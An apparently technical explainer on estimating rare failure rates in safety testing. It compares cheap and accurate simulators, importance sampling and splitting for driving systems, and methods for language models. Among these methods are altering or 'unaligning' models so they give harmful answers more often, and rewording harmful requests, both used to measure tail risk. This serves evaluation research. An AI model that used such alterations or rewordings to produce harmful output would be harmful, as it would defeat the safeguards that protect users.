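Testers often describe a cheap simulator by how often its verdict matches the accurate one. That figure can be high when the cheap simulator is useless as a control variate. Suppose a team runs 1,000 scenarios in both simulators, with these results:

| | Fails in the accurate simulator | Passes in the accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in the cheap simulator | 5 | 45 |
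| Passes in the cheap simulator | 45 | 905 |

The verdicts match in 910 scenarios, so agreement is 91%. But two independent simulators that each failed 5% of scenarios at random would still agree 90.5% of the time, mostly because both pass nearly everything. Agreement would rise to 95% if one of them passed every scenario without running it.

For yes/no verdicts the correlation is

ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂)/√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

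where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and p₁₂ is the share of scenarios that fail in both. Here it is (0.005 − 0.0025)/0.0475, or about 0.05. That is far below the 0.28 needed at a cost ratio of 50. In fact it would take a cost ratio of about 1,440 for this simulator to be of any use.

Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) stress in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* that the correlation also has to be between the verdicts themselves. Two driving simulators might agree closely on how near a car came to a pedestrian but disagree on which close calls were collisions. If the smallest gap follows a normal distribution in both simulators, with a correlation of 0.9, the correlation between the verdicts is only about 0.62 when 5% of scenarios fail and about 0.44 when one in 1,000 fails. If an accurate episode costs 50 times as much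 as a cheap one, the variance left is 32% for the average gap, 76% for the 5% failure rate and 92% for the one-in-1,000 rate. Chaudhuri and Willcox therefore recommend control variates when the cheap model is informative across the whole range of scenarios. For failures confined to a small region, they prefer importance sampling, in which the cheap model helps decide where to run the accurate one.

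With continuous measurements, a constant bias in the crude simulator, such as making every gap a metre too short, does not affect its correlation with the accurate simulator. With pass/fail verdicts, the same bias changes which scenarios fail and so limits the correlation. For example, if 2% of scenarios fail in the accurate simulator and 10% fail in the crude one, including all of that 2%, the correlation is only 0.43 even though the crude simulator misses no failures. The tester can often raise the correlation by using a stricter definition of failure in the crude simulator, or by using the gap itself as the control variate. The estimate stays unbiased provided the tester chooses what to measure before the runs used in the estimate, because the correction averages zero whatever is measured in the crude simulator.

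Randomness in the agent also limits the correlation between cheap and accurate episodes. Peherstorfer and colleagues assume that both models receive the same random input and that nothing else varies. Two driving simulators can come close to this by using the same pedestrian movements and weather. A language model, though, may act differently each time it meets the same scenario, and the tester can't easily make it repeat its choices in another environment. If an agent runs twice in the same environment, the correlation between its two verdicts is the share of the variance that lies between scenarios, τ²/(τ² + ω²). In the GAIA measurements by Mustahsan and colleagues, that share was between 30% and 77%. If safety tests are similar, a cheap environment that perfectly reproduced the accurate one would give a correlation of at most 0.77, which is below the 0.81 needed for GPT-6 Luna. Averaging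 several cheap runs of each scenario would raise the correlation, but also the cost.

### More than two simulators

Some testers have a whole series of simulators. Multilevel Monte Carlo, the oldest of the methods for this case, suits a series in which each level is a refinement of the one before, such as a driving simulator with time steps of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 seconds. Let V₁, V₂ and V₃ be the verdicts at the three levels, from coarsest to finest. The finest level's failure rate can be written as

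E[V₃] = E[V₁] + E[V₂ − V₁] + E[V₃ − V₂].

The tester estimates each of the three terms separately. The first needs many runs, but each takes little compute. The other two need paired runs at neighbouring levels of simulator accuracy. If the more accurate simulator rarely changes the verdict, the differences have little variance and a few paired runs are enough.

Multilevel Monte Carlo in effect gives every correction a weight of 1. This works when the simulators are refinements of a single one, but it can fail badly when they are unrelated. In the driving example, the difference between the accurate and crude verdicts has a variance of 0.0199, slightly more than the 0.0196 of the accurate verdict alone. A correction with a weight of 1 would be useless even if crude runs took no compute. With the best weight, 0.49, the variance falls to 0.0125.

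Multifidelity Monte Carlo, a method by Peherstorfer and colleagues, chooses the weights from the correlations, so the simulators need not be refinements of one another. The simulator that uses the least compute typically runs every scenario, and each more accurate one runs a smaller subset of them. Adding a simulator can make the estimate worse. In one of their examples, the second simulator uses a tenth as much compute as the accurate one and has a correlation of 0.4 with it. Adding a third simulator that uses less compute and has a lower correlation can't make this combination worthwhile, so the tester has to change or drop the second one. Their procedure therefore tries every subset of the simulators, which takes negligible time for fewer than about ten.

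Peherstorfer and colleagues report savings of up to four orders of magnitude, but on problems much easier than safety testing. In one, which estimated the average bending of a damaged plate, even the least accurate of five faster models had a correlation of 0.998 with the accurate one. The output was a smooth physical quantity, and the researchers had fitted several of the faster models to the accurate model's results. Two independently built driving simulators are unlikely to correlate that closely on yes/no verdicts.

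Approximate control variates generalize both methods. They let the tester choose which scenarios each simulator shares with the others, and they set the weights jointly from the correlations among the simulators. This helps when the crude simulators predict different parts of the accurate simulator's results. Suppose one crude simulator reproduces some of the braking failures and another reproduces some of the perception failures. Each has a correlation of about 0.5 with the accurate verdict, and they are uncorrelated with each other. For a given number of accurate runs, multifidelity Monte Carlo can remove at most about 25% of the variance, because its limit depends on the best single simulator, while approximate control variates can remove up to 50%. A related method, the multilevel best linear unbiased estimator, divides the simulators into groups that run the same scenarios and combines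 the groups' results by least squares.

None of these methods is always best. *Multi Model Monte Carlo with Python (MXMCPy)* (Bomarito, Warner and colleagues, 2020) describes NASA software that takes a small set of pilot runs (runs of every simulator on the same scenarios) and predicts the variance each method would achieve with the remaining budget. The user can then pick the method with the lowest predicted variance. This is convenient, but the predictions can be badly wrong when there are few pilot runs.

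### Small budgets and unknown correlations

The formulas for the best split give fractional numbers of runs. With a small budget, the best number of accurate runs may be less than one. Rounding it down to zero biases the estimate, because no accurate runs remain to correct the others, while rounding up can exceed the budget. Gruber, Gunzburger and colleagues (2022), in *A Multifidelity Monte Carlo Method for Realistic Computational Budgets*, fix the number of accurate runs at one and re-optimize the rest. They tested this on a formula for the strength of a short column, with a compute budget equal to two accurate runs. Rounding up would have used as much compute as 3.15 accurate runs. The new method used one accurate run, one run of a model that needs less compute and ten of a model that needs even less. Its mean squared error was about a fifth of that from using the whole budget on accurate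 runs. With a budget equal to 64 accurate runs, it was about a thirteenth.

These gains depend on correlations above 0.998. Gruber and colleagues measured those correlations with 1,000 runs of each model, which took about 925 times the smallest budget they tested. A real tester's budget would have to cover those runs. Rounding is a problem mainly when the correlation is so high that few accurate runs are needed. At a correlation of 0.60, the driving team's best plan has hundreds of accurate runs, so rounding makes no difference, and the team's problem is that it doesn't know the correlation.

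Stanley, Coons and colleagues (2026), in *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot sampling*, studied pilots of 5 to 20 runs, which they describe as typical when accurate runs take a lot of computation. They simulated sets of four models with known correlations, estimated the correlations from small pilots, and computed how well each method would actually perform with those estimates. The more flexible methods did better with large pilots, but with fewer than about ten pilot runs, multifidelity Monte Carlo was usually better, because the flexible methods fitted their plans to chance patterns in the pilot. The flexible methods could also understate their variance by a factor of ten. A tester who picks the method with the lowest predicted variance after a small pilot may therefore be picking the one that understates its variance the most.

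Stanley and colleagues also devised a correction for the estimated correlation, designed to perform as well as possible in the worst case across the correlations that are plausible given the pilot runs. In NASA simulations of a sounding rocket, with pilots of five runs, the correction reduced the mean squared error by about 8% on average over 16 outputs. For the rocket's final speed, mixing simulators improved on accurate runs alone, on average, only when the correction was used.

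Yes/no safety verdicts make small pilots even less informative. A pilot of 50 paired runs would cost the driving team $1,010. At a failure rate of 2%, the accurate simulator would produce one failure on average, and none 36% of the time. If the team then discarded the pilot and spent the remaining $4,990 on the best mixture, the variance would be 89% of what $6,000 of accurate runs would give, compared with 74% if the team had known the correlation from the start. The pilot would use up more than half the gain from mixing and give only a very poor estimate of the correlation.

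With only two simulators, the plan doesn't need a good estimate of the correlation. If the team assumed 0.45 or 0.75 when the truth was 0.60, and so used the wrong split and weight, the variance would be only about 4% above the minimum. A rough figure from an earlier version of the driving software may be enough. An outdated figure only reduces the gain, because any weight fixed in advance keeps the test's estimate unbiased. If the correlation were below 0.2, however, mixing wouldn't help at all.

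Researchers differ on whether the pilot runs should also count towards the final estimate. Coons, Jivani and Huan (2026) keep them separate in *Active Pilot Sampling for Multi-fidelity Estimation in Stochastic Optimization*, because the estimate is unbiased only if the weights are independent of the runs they are applied to. Dai, Tchelepi and Tartakovsky (2026) report experiments in *Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest* in which reusing the pilot lowered the mean squared error despite the bias. If a safety tester can do only a few hundred accurate runs, discarding 50 as a pilot is hard to justify. The tester can avoid the bias by splitting the paired runs into two halves and using the weight estimated from each half to correct the other.

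Other methods set the amount to spend on learning the correlations during testing. *Bayesian Covariance Uncertainty for Adaptive Pilot-Sampling Termination in Multi-fidelity Uncertainty Quantification* (Coons, Jivani and Huan, 2025) starts from a prior belief about the correlations, updates it as pilot results come in, and weighs the loss from a poor plan against the cost of more pilot runs. *Optimally balancing exploration and exploitation to automate multi-fidelity statistical estimation* (Dixon, Gorodetsky and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm for multi-armed bandits, problems in which a gambler must learn which slot machine pays best while playing. The algorithm runs all the simulators on the same scenarios and repeatedly estimates what the final error would be if these shared runs stopped there. When more shared runs no longer seem worthwhile, it spends the remaining money on the most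 useful cheap simulators and predicts the accurate simulator's average from theirs.

Dixon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a model of a material bending under load, with four versions that needed less compute and whose correlations with the accurate one ranged from −0.15 to 0.98. With budgets equivalent to about 100 to 500 accurate runs, its error was close to that of the best linear unbiased estimator with known correlations, even though the algorithm had to spend part of its budget estimating them. This is encouraging for budgets of the driving team's size. But each run of the bending model gives a continuous measurement, whereas 100 driving runs at a failure rate of 2% contain about two failures, so the algorithm would learn much more slowly from safety verdicts.

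The correlation may differ between driving policies, as the bias did in the SceneFactory experiment, so what a tester learns about one version of an agent may not apply to the next. The 2026 method of Coons, Jivani and Huan addresses a similar problem in engineering, where the correlations vary between designs. It fits a statistical model to pilot runs at selected designs, predicts the correlations for untried designs, and adds pilot runs where the predictions are most uncertain and the design looks promising. On a benchmark and a sensor-placement problem, this gave better designs than accurate runs alone, even when the pilot runs counted toward the total budget. A driving team could try the same approach across software versions if it could describe the versions by a few numbers that change gradually, as engineers can with a sensor's position.

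## How many episodes does a rare failure need?

Serious failures are usually rare, which makes their rate expensive to measure by counting. If an agent fails with probability p per episode, n episodes contain about np failures, and this number typically varies by about √(np) from one batch to the next. The relative error of the estimated rate, ε, is therefore about 1/√(np), so the tester needs about

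n ≈ 1/(pε²)

episodes. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, use this formula to explain why plain counting is impractical for driving systems. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, a relative error of 10% takes a million episodes, about 100 of which fail. At the prices in the driving example, they would cost $200,000 in the crude simulator and $20 million in the accurate one. The 10% is a standard error, so a tester who wants to be 95% sure of landing within 10% of the true rate needs nearly four times as many.

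### No failures in n episodes

With fewer episodes, the tester will often see no failures. An agent with failure rate p has probability (1 − p)^n of getting through n independent episodes without failing. This is roughly e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. After n episodes without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation that recorded no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. The upper bound on the misgrading rate is about 0.11%, so the model could still misgrade about once in every 930 runs. The same arithmetic limits tests that replay real conversations before a release. For cars, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief,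 Bai and colleagues, 2021) puts the human benchmark at about 1.5 accidents per 100 million miles, a figure that fits fatal accidents better than minor ones. A driverless fleet would have to drive 200 million miles without such an accident to show that it does better.

These bounds assume that every real failure would also appear in the test. If only a share q of real failures appear in the simulator, its episodes reveal them at a rate of qp, and n episodes without a failure show only that qp is below 3/n. The bound on the real failure rate weakens to

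3/(nq).

A budget B pays for B/c episodes at a cost of c each, so the bound is 3c/(Bq), where q is the share of real failures the environment reproduces. The environment with the highest q/c therefore gives the tightest bound. If the accurate driving simulator reproduces every real failure, $6,000 pays for 300 episodes and gives a bound of 1%. For the same money, a crude simulator that reproduces half of them runs 30,000 episodes and gives a bound of 0.02%. Because its episodes cost a hundredth as much, the crude simulator would give the tighter bound even if it reproduced only 2% of real failures. Cheaper environments save less when testing language agents. Based on the TideSand cost measurements, even a free environment would have to reproduce 84% of the failures to match the accurate one for GPT-6 Sol, and 26% for GPT-6 Luna.

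The comparison makes crude simulators look better than they are, though, because q averages over different kinds of failure. If the simulator has no camera, q is zero for perception faults, and 30,000 clean episodes put no bound on their rate. Testers should calculate a separate bound for each kind of failure they care about.

Testers also have to measure q, for instance by replaying known real failures in the simulator. If 15 out of 30 reproduce, the 95% lower limit on q is about 0.34, which is safer to use than 0.5. Failures that nobody has seen yet may reproduce less often than known ones, because engineers improve simulators in response to failures they know about.

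False alarms also make the zero-failure bound harder to use. The crude driving simulator fails 3% of episodes, so 30,000 episodes would produce about 900 failures. The team could still use the bound only if it re-ran all 900 in the accurate simulator, at a cost of $18,000, and none recurred. The bound is therefore most useful for serious failures for which the simulator rarely gives false alarms.

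### Importance sampling

Plain sampling spends most of its episodes on situations that the agent handles easily. In importance sampling, the tester draws scenarios from a distribution g(x) that favours dangerous ones, in place of p(x), their distribution in real use. Each failure then counts with a weight of

w(x) = p(x)/g(x),

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of all episodes:

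(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)·1{episode i fails}.

If the tester draws a scenario 50 times as often as it would normally occur, each draw counts as one fiftieth of an episode. The estimate is right on average as long as g(x) is above zero for every scenario in which the agent can fail.

Suppose a car fails in 1% of drives with low sun in its camera and never otherwise, and 1% of real drives have low sun. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 episodes sampled to match real driving would contain about one failure. If the tester instead gives half the episodes low sun, about 5,000 have it and about 50 of those fail. Each failure is weighted by the real share of low-sun drives divided by the share in the test, which is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The 50 weights add up to 1, and dividing by 10,000 episodes gives the correct rate. The relative error is about 14%. Without the extra low-sun episodes, the tester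 would need about 500,000 episodes to get the same relative error.

The ideal g would draw only failures, in proportion to p(x), but the tester would have to know in advance which scenarios fail. The cross-entropy method approximates the ideal g by running a batch of episodes, picking the most dangerous ones (often the top 1% to 20%), shifting g towards the scenarios that produced them, and repeating. This requires a measure of danger for episodes that don't end in failure. Driving studies often use the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction.

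### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Let f be the smallest gap between the car and anything else during an episode, and let L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K be shrinking gaps, the last of which means a collision. Then

P(f < L_K) = P(f < L₁) × P(f < L₂ | f < L₁) × … × P(f < L_K | f < L_{K−1}).

Suppose the tester runs 1,000 episodes, and the closest 100 come within five metres of another vehicle. The first factor is 0.1. The tester keeps those 100 and replaces the other 900 with variations on them that also come within five metres. In this second batch of 1,000, the closest 100 come within two metres. The tester repeats the procedure twice more. In the third batch the closest 100 come within half a metre, and in the fourth 100 episodes end in a collision. The estimated probability of a collision is therefore 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The tester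 has run 3,700 episodes, 1,000 in the first batch and 900 new ones in each of the other three.

If each batch were an independent sample, the relative error would be about 19%, and plain counting would need about 280,000 episodes to match that error. A failure ten times rarer would take one more batch, while plain counting would need ten times as many episodes. In practice the advantage is smaller, because the variations resemble one another and some attempts don't come close enough.

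Testers can produce the variations by slightly changing the starting conditions. They can also copy an episode up to the moment it crosses the threshold and continue from there with new random events. Continuing from the middle requires a simulator that can save and restore its state, so it is impossible on a proving ground or a live website. Importance sampling requires only control over the scenarios and knowledge of how often they occur, so it can work in physical tests.

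### Savings in driving tests

The driving results date from 2018 to 2024, so the failure rates describe old software, but the comparisons between methods are still useful.

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated six cars on a stretch of the I-80 highway in California, with the other drivers modelled on recorded traffic. They estimated how often the time to collision fell below a threshold, using importance sampling with a sampler trained by the cross-entropy method. They report savings of 2 to 20 times over plain sampling, but their comparisons leave out the episodes used to train the sampler. For a driving system without a camera, training took 500,000 episodes. The 100,000 weighted episodes that followed had 2 to 16 times less variance than plain ones, so they gave an estimate as precise as 200,000 to 1.6 million plain episodes would. With training included, importance sampling took 600,000 episodes,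 which is between three times as many as plain sampling and fewer than half as many, depending on the threshold.

Importance sampling did better on a system with a camera. Episodes took about 15 times as long, but O'Kelly and colleagues had already tuned the method on the faster system, and training needed only 20,000 episodes. At the strictest threshold, importance sampling had about a sixth of the variance of plain counting with the same number of episodes. Even with the training episodes included, plain counting would have needed about four and a half times as many episodes to reach the same variance.

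Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, included the episodes used for learning in their comparison. They tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, in the CARLA simulator with five other cars and varying weather. An episode lasted up to ten seconds and counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. Splitting reduced the variance by up to ten times compared with the same number of plain episodes, but plain counting did better for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. They then trained an importance sampler on the failures that splitting had found. This reduced the variance by about 100 times, even when they gave plain counting as many extra episodes as splitting had used. OpenPilot failed in about 1 in 10,000 episodes, or once every 1,250 miles.

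*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) compared the methods on a four-second lane change in which the only randomness was error in the car's detection of other vehicles. It measured how often the car broke four traffic rules and used 100,000 plain episodes as the reference.

| Rule | Reference rate | 250 plain episodes | Learned importance sampler | Splitting |
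|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 1.2% | 0.0007% | 0.88% |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 0.20% | 0 | almost 0 | 0.15% |
| Don't hold up traffic | 0.36% | 0 | almost 0 | 0.47% |
| Don't go faster than traffic on the left | 0.0048% | 0 | 0 | 0.035% |

Splitting gave the best estimates for three of the rules. For the most rarely violated rule, its estimate was about seven times too high, though even the reference rate is based on only about five violations. The comparison is unfair to plain counting, because splitting began with 250 episodes and replaced 25 at every stage, so it needed about 53 stages and 1,300 partial re-runs to reach a rate of 0.36%. Its estimates of that rate still varied by about 70% between repetitions, while about 1,600 plain episodes would have had a relative error of about 40%. This agrees with the OpenPilot result that splitting isn't worthwhile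 until failures are rarer than about 1 in 1,000.

### Falsely low rates

The learned importance sampler in the table gave an estimated violation rate near zero for a rule that the car broke in nearly 1% of episodes. For the rule about holding up traffic, Innes and Ramamoorthy found that the sampler produced more violations as training went on, but the estimated rate fell. The sampler had apparently concentrated on a few very unlikely ways of breaking the rule, which had tiny weights, and undersampled the common ones.

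This can happen without warning in the low-sun example. Suppose the car also fails in 1% of snowy drives, and 1% of real drives are snowy, so the true failure rate is 2 in 10,000. The tester's sampler learned about low sun first and now draws snow only once in 100,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 episodes will almost certainly contain no failure in snow. The estimate will then be 1 in 10,000, half the true rate, with a reported relative error of 14%. In theory the estimate is still unbiased, because very rarely a failure in snow turns up with a weight of 1,000 and raises it by ten percentage points.

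Arief and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple case, where a normally distributed quantity causes failure at either extreme and the sampler centres on one extreme. Unless the number of episodes is enormous, the estimate is close to the rate of the failures the sampler covers, and the reported error is small. In one of their experiments, which had two separate regions of failure, a simple cross-entropy sampler found only one. Its estimates were about 50% too low, though the reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low in the same experiment, so it can miss failures too.

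*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports the same problem with a simulated pendulum that can fall left or right. A cross-entropy sampler produced falls in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 episodes, its estimates of the failure probability were on average 54% too low, and they varied so little that repeating the test would not have exposed the error. On an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the estimate from a sampler based on reinforcement learning was 91% too low.

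The highway study may have had a milder version of the problem. O'Kelly and colleagues compared importance sampling with plain counting at eight thresholds for the two driving systems, and importance sampling gave the lower rate at seven. This pattern could be chance, because the differences are at most about two and a half standard errors and the thresholds overlap.

Delecki and colleagues reduced the error by having the sampler choose each disturbance based on the system's current state. The sampler could then push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning. Its average error was 6% on the pendulum and between 9% and 18% on three other systems, including a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. These are good results, but they don't guarantee that the sampler will find every kind of failure in a new system.

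A simple precaution is to draw a tenth of the episodes from p(x), which limits the weight of any failure to 10. In a test of 10,000 episodes, a single failure in snow would then raise the estimate by at most 0.1 percentage points instead of ten, though that is still five times the true rate. Only 1,000 of the episodes are ordinary ones, so if none of those fails in an unexpected way, the upper bound on the rate of missed failures is 3/1,000, which is far above the rate the tester is trying to measure.

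To get a stronger guarantee, a tester has to assume something about where failures lie. Arief and colleagues assume that if a scenario fails, every more extreme version of it fails too. Under this assumption, a car that copes when the vehicle ahead brakes hard must also cope when that vehicle brakes gently, so each safe episode shows that a block of milder scenarios is safe too. Their method trains a classifier on a first batch of episodes and adjusts it until everything it marks as safe lies inside those blocks. The remaining region contains all the failures and some safe scenarios. The method finds the most likely points of that region and uses an importance sampler that covers all of them to estimate the region's probability, which is an upper bound on the failure rate.

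The bound was at most 2.5 times the true rate on a random-walk problem. For a simple cruise-control model following a human driver, about 1,000 runs taking 400 seconds were enough to assess whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million. Arief and colleagues estimate that plain simulation would take 3.7 months. They checked the assumption by plotting 5 of the 15 variables in pairs. The assumption is plausible for braking but much less so for cameras, since sunlight may blind a camera at one angle but not at a steeper or shallower one.

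### Forecasts from the riskiest prompts

A language model's risk varies between prompts as well as between answers to the same prompt. To account for the variation between prompts, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each test prompt's probability of producing a bad output and use the riskiest ones to predict what will happen when the model receives many more prompts.

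Let Q(n) be the failure probability that a prompt must exceed to be among the riskiest 1 in n. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n, −log Q(n) follows a power law, so it shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose Q(100) is 1 in 1,000,000 and Q(1,000) is 1 in 10,000. Then −log Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2 (in natural logarithms). Two more reductions of a third give 6.1 and 4.1, so the forecast is about 0.2% for Q(10,000) and 1.7% for Q(100,000). In practice, they fit the power law to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

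Jones and colleagues applied this to prompts that ask for dangerous chemical or biological information, using several Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (about fiftyfold), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. The simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the power law.

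The 900 prompts took little computation because, in most of the experiments, a bad output meant one specific sentence, whose probability the researchers could read directly from the model. For a wider range of bad outputs, they had to sample each prompt 100 to 500 times. At 100 samples each, 900 prompts take 90,000 answers, the same as running 90,000 prompts once. An agent's failure usually depends on a whole episode, so the forecast may not reduce the number of episodes a tester has to run unless there is a quicker way to measure each scenario's risk. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, the forecasts were still right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt's chance of a bad output would exceed 50%.

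Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many cheap prompts from one model or a few expensive prompts from another. The cheap prompts cost a tenth to a hundredth as much, and the goal was to find the single most effective prompt. The forecast picked the better model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. The improvement is modest, but the forecast needs only 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model.

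The forecasts assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the two distributions differ, for instance when attackers adapt to the model, and they did not extrapolate by more than a factor of 1,000.

### Altered versions of the model

Researchers have used importance sampling to measure a single prompt's risk with fewer samples. They alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each bad answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the altered version's. These weights are exact because both models assign a probability to every answer, whereas in driving p(x) is an estimate of how traffic behaves.

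In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Using altered versions of the models, Angell and colleagues matched plain estimates of each request's risk with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples are enough for rates of about 1 in 10,000.

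The evidence is thin at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The plain estimates used for comparison come from 10,000 answers per request, which at that rate include one harmful answer on average, and the comparison excludes requests with no harmful answers. The comparison is a good check for rates of about 1 in 1,000, but it can't confirm the much lower rates that the method also reports, some of them below one in a billion.

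Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a model still fails after training meant to prevent the failure. One example is a model that compares secret tokens in a way that leaks timing information. They gradually strengthen the alteration, use the models' own probabilities to choose a suitable strength, and label about 1,000 outputs at that strength. In the timing example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. The probabilities of those failures also show how quickly the failure rate changes with the strength of the alteration, so the researchers can extrapolate to the unaltered model:

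log P(target) ≈ log P(altered) − slope × distance.

Here the distance is the difference in strength between the altered model and the target. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate that the researchers measured directly, which in some tests was as low as about 1 in 100,000. A thousand plain samples without a failure would have given only an upper bound of 0.3%. However, the extrapolation is sensitive to the slope. In an extrapolation from a failure rate of 12% to one of 1 in 100,000, a 10% error in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of about 2.6.

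Reichherzer and colleagues also tried importance sampling on the same outputs. It was more accurate than the extrapolation for short expressions that could fail in only one way. For longer pieces of code that could fail in several ways, the altered model did not always reproduce all of the failures, and importance sampling sometimes gave estimates that were far off. The extrapolation avoided these large errors. Importance sampling had the same weakness in the pendulum experiment.

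Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Their method trains the altered version without needing any examples of the event. They tested it on more than 300 events with known probabilities, down to one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is imprecise, but plain sampling would not produce the event even once. The tests covered events that a program can check, such as whether certain tokens appear in the output, and the largest model had 2.6 billion parameters. It is unknown how well the method works for harmful actions by a large agent.

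Splitting is harder to apply to language models because it needs a measure of how close an episode came to failure. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data through a combination of tool calls. The agent either deletes the data or doesn't, and there is no obvious measure of closeness like the gap between two cars.

### Fewer episodes, more dependence on accuracy

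Like running more episodes, importance sampling and splitting reduce the variance but not the simulator's bias. If simulated low sun makes the car fail twice as often as real low sun, 10,000 plain episodes would contain about two failures, and the tester would know that the estimate was poor. With importance sampling, they would contain about 100 failures, and the 95% confidence interval would exclude the true rate. In the bound 3/(nq), these methods act like a larger n but don't change q.

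Reducing the variance also changes which simulator is better. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 episodes of an accurate simulator that costs $20 per episode, and in 1.5 in 10,000 episodes of a crude one that costs 20 cents. With plain counting, the crude simulator gives the better estimate up to a budget of about $790,000. If importance sampling reduces the variance fiftyfold in both simulators, that break-even budget falls to about $16,000. A team that uses variance reduction should therefore be more willing to pay for accuracy than one that uses plain counting.

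Simulators may also be less accurate in the conditions where these methods concentrate episodes. Many of OpenPilot's simulated crashes happened when direct sun or heavy rain disrupted its vision system, so the failure rate depended on how well CARLA draws glare and rain. Most cars with OpenPilot also have radar, which CARLA couldn't simulate at the time, and Norden and colleagues accept that radar might have prevented some of the crashes. Innes and Ramamoorthy generated detection errors with a statistical model fitted to 65,500 real measurements, and they acknowledge that it may not represent the tested conditions accurately. In the highway study, the program measured the time to collision from the centre of the car, which made sideswipes look more dangerous than front or rear collisions, so the sampler produced many sideswipes.

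Some of this is avoidable. O'Kelly and colleagues restricted the search so that the simulated drivers behaved reasonably like humans, and the weights reduce the influence of far-fetched scenarios. They and Norden and colleagues both argue that their methods still find dangerous scenarios when the traffic model is somewhat wrong. That is a good reason to use the methods to find failures, but not to trust their estimates of the failure rate. None of the three driving studies re-ran its failures in a more accurate simulator or on a track, so the claim that simulators are less accurate in these conditions is still an inference.

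Improving or checking a simulator's accuracy can also take less work when failures are concentrated in a few conditions. OpenPilot's failures fell into four groups, defined by the weather and the relative speed of the cars. A team with that result could improve only the simulator's glare and rain, or compare a few dozen of the failed episodes with track tests.

When a language model answers a single prompt, the test runs the real model and needs no simulated physics. The result still depends on the prompts and the judge. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated risk often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore of little use unless users write their requests that way.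 If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 safe answers, no sampling method can measure a failure rate far below that.

Multi-turn tests still need a simulator. Angell and colleagues explain that their method would then need a model of how users respond, and any mistakes in that model would carry over into the estimate. Testing an agent with tools would also require realistic tool responses. The altered version would often take actions that the original almost never takes, and a sandbox built for ordinary tasks may respond to them unrealistically or not at all.

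## Can a cheap simulator find failures that are real?

A search for failures in a cheap simulator can produce false alarms, which are scenarios that fail there but pass in the accurate simulator, and can overlook missed failures, which pass there but would have failed in the accurate one. Each false alarm wastes a confirmation run. Missed failures are harder to notice because testers rarely re-run a scenario that has passed. A failure that also occurs in the accurate simulator is called a validated failure, although that simulator may still differ from real road conditions.

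Counting every failure in the cheap simulator gives a search credit for false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead measures the share of selected failures that also occur in a simulator not used in the search. This share is a useful check on false alarms, but a search that found only one failure would score 100% if that failure were confirmed. For a tester with a limited budget, the better measure is the number of confirmed failures per unit of budget, with the confirmation runs counted against the budget.

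Suppose the tester draws scenarios at random, runs each in the cheap simulator at a cost of c_L, and re-runs every failure in the accurate simulator at a cost of c_H. Let p_L and p_H be the failure rates in the two simulators, and q the share of the accurate simulator's failures that the cheap one reproduces. Screening one scenario costs c_L + p_L·c_H on average and produces a validated failure with probability q·p_H. Each validated failure therefore costs

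(c_L + p_L·c_H)/(q·p_H).

With the accurate simulator alone, each costs c_H/p_H. Screening is the better choice when

q > c_L/c_H + p_L.

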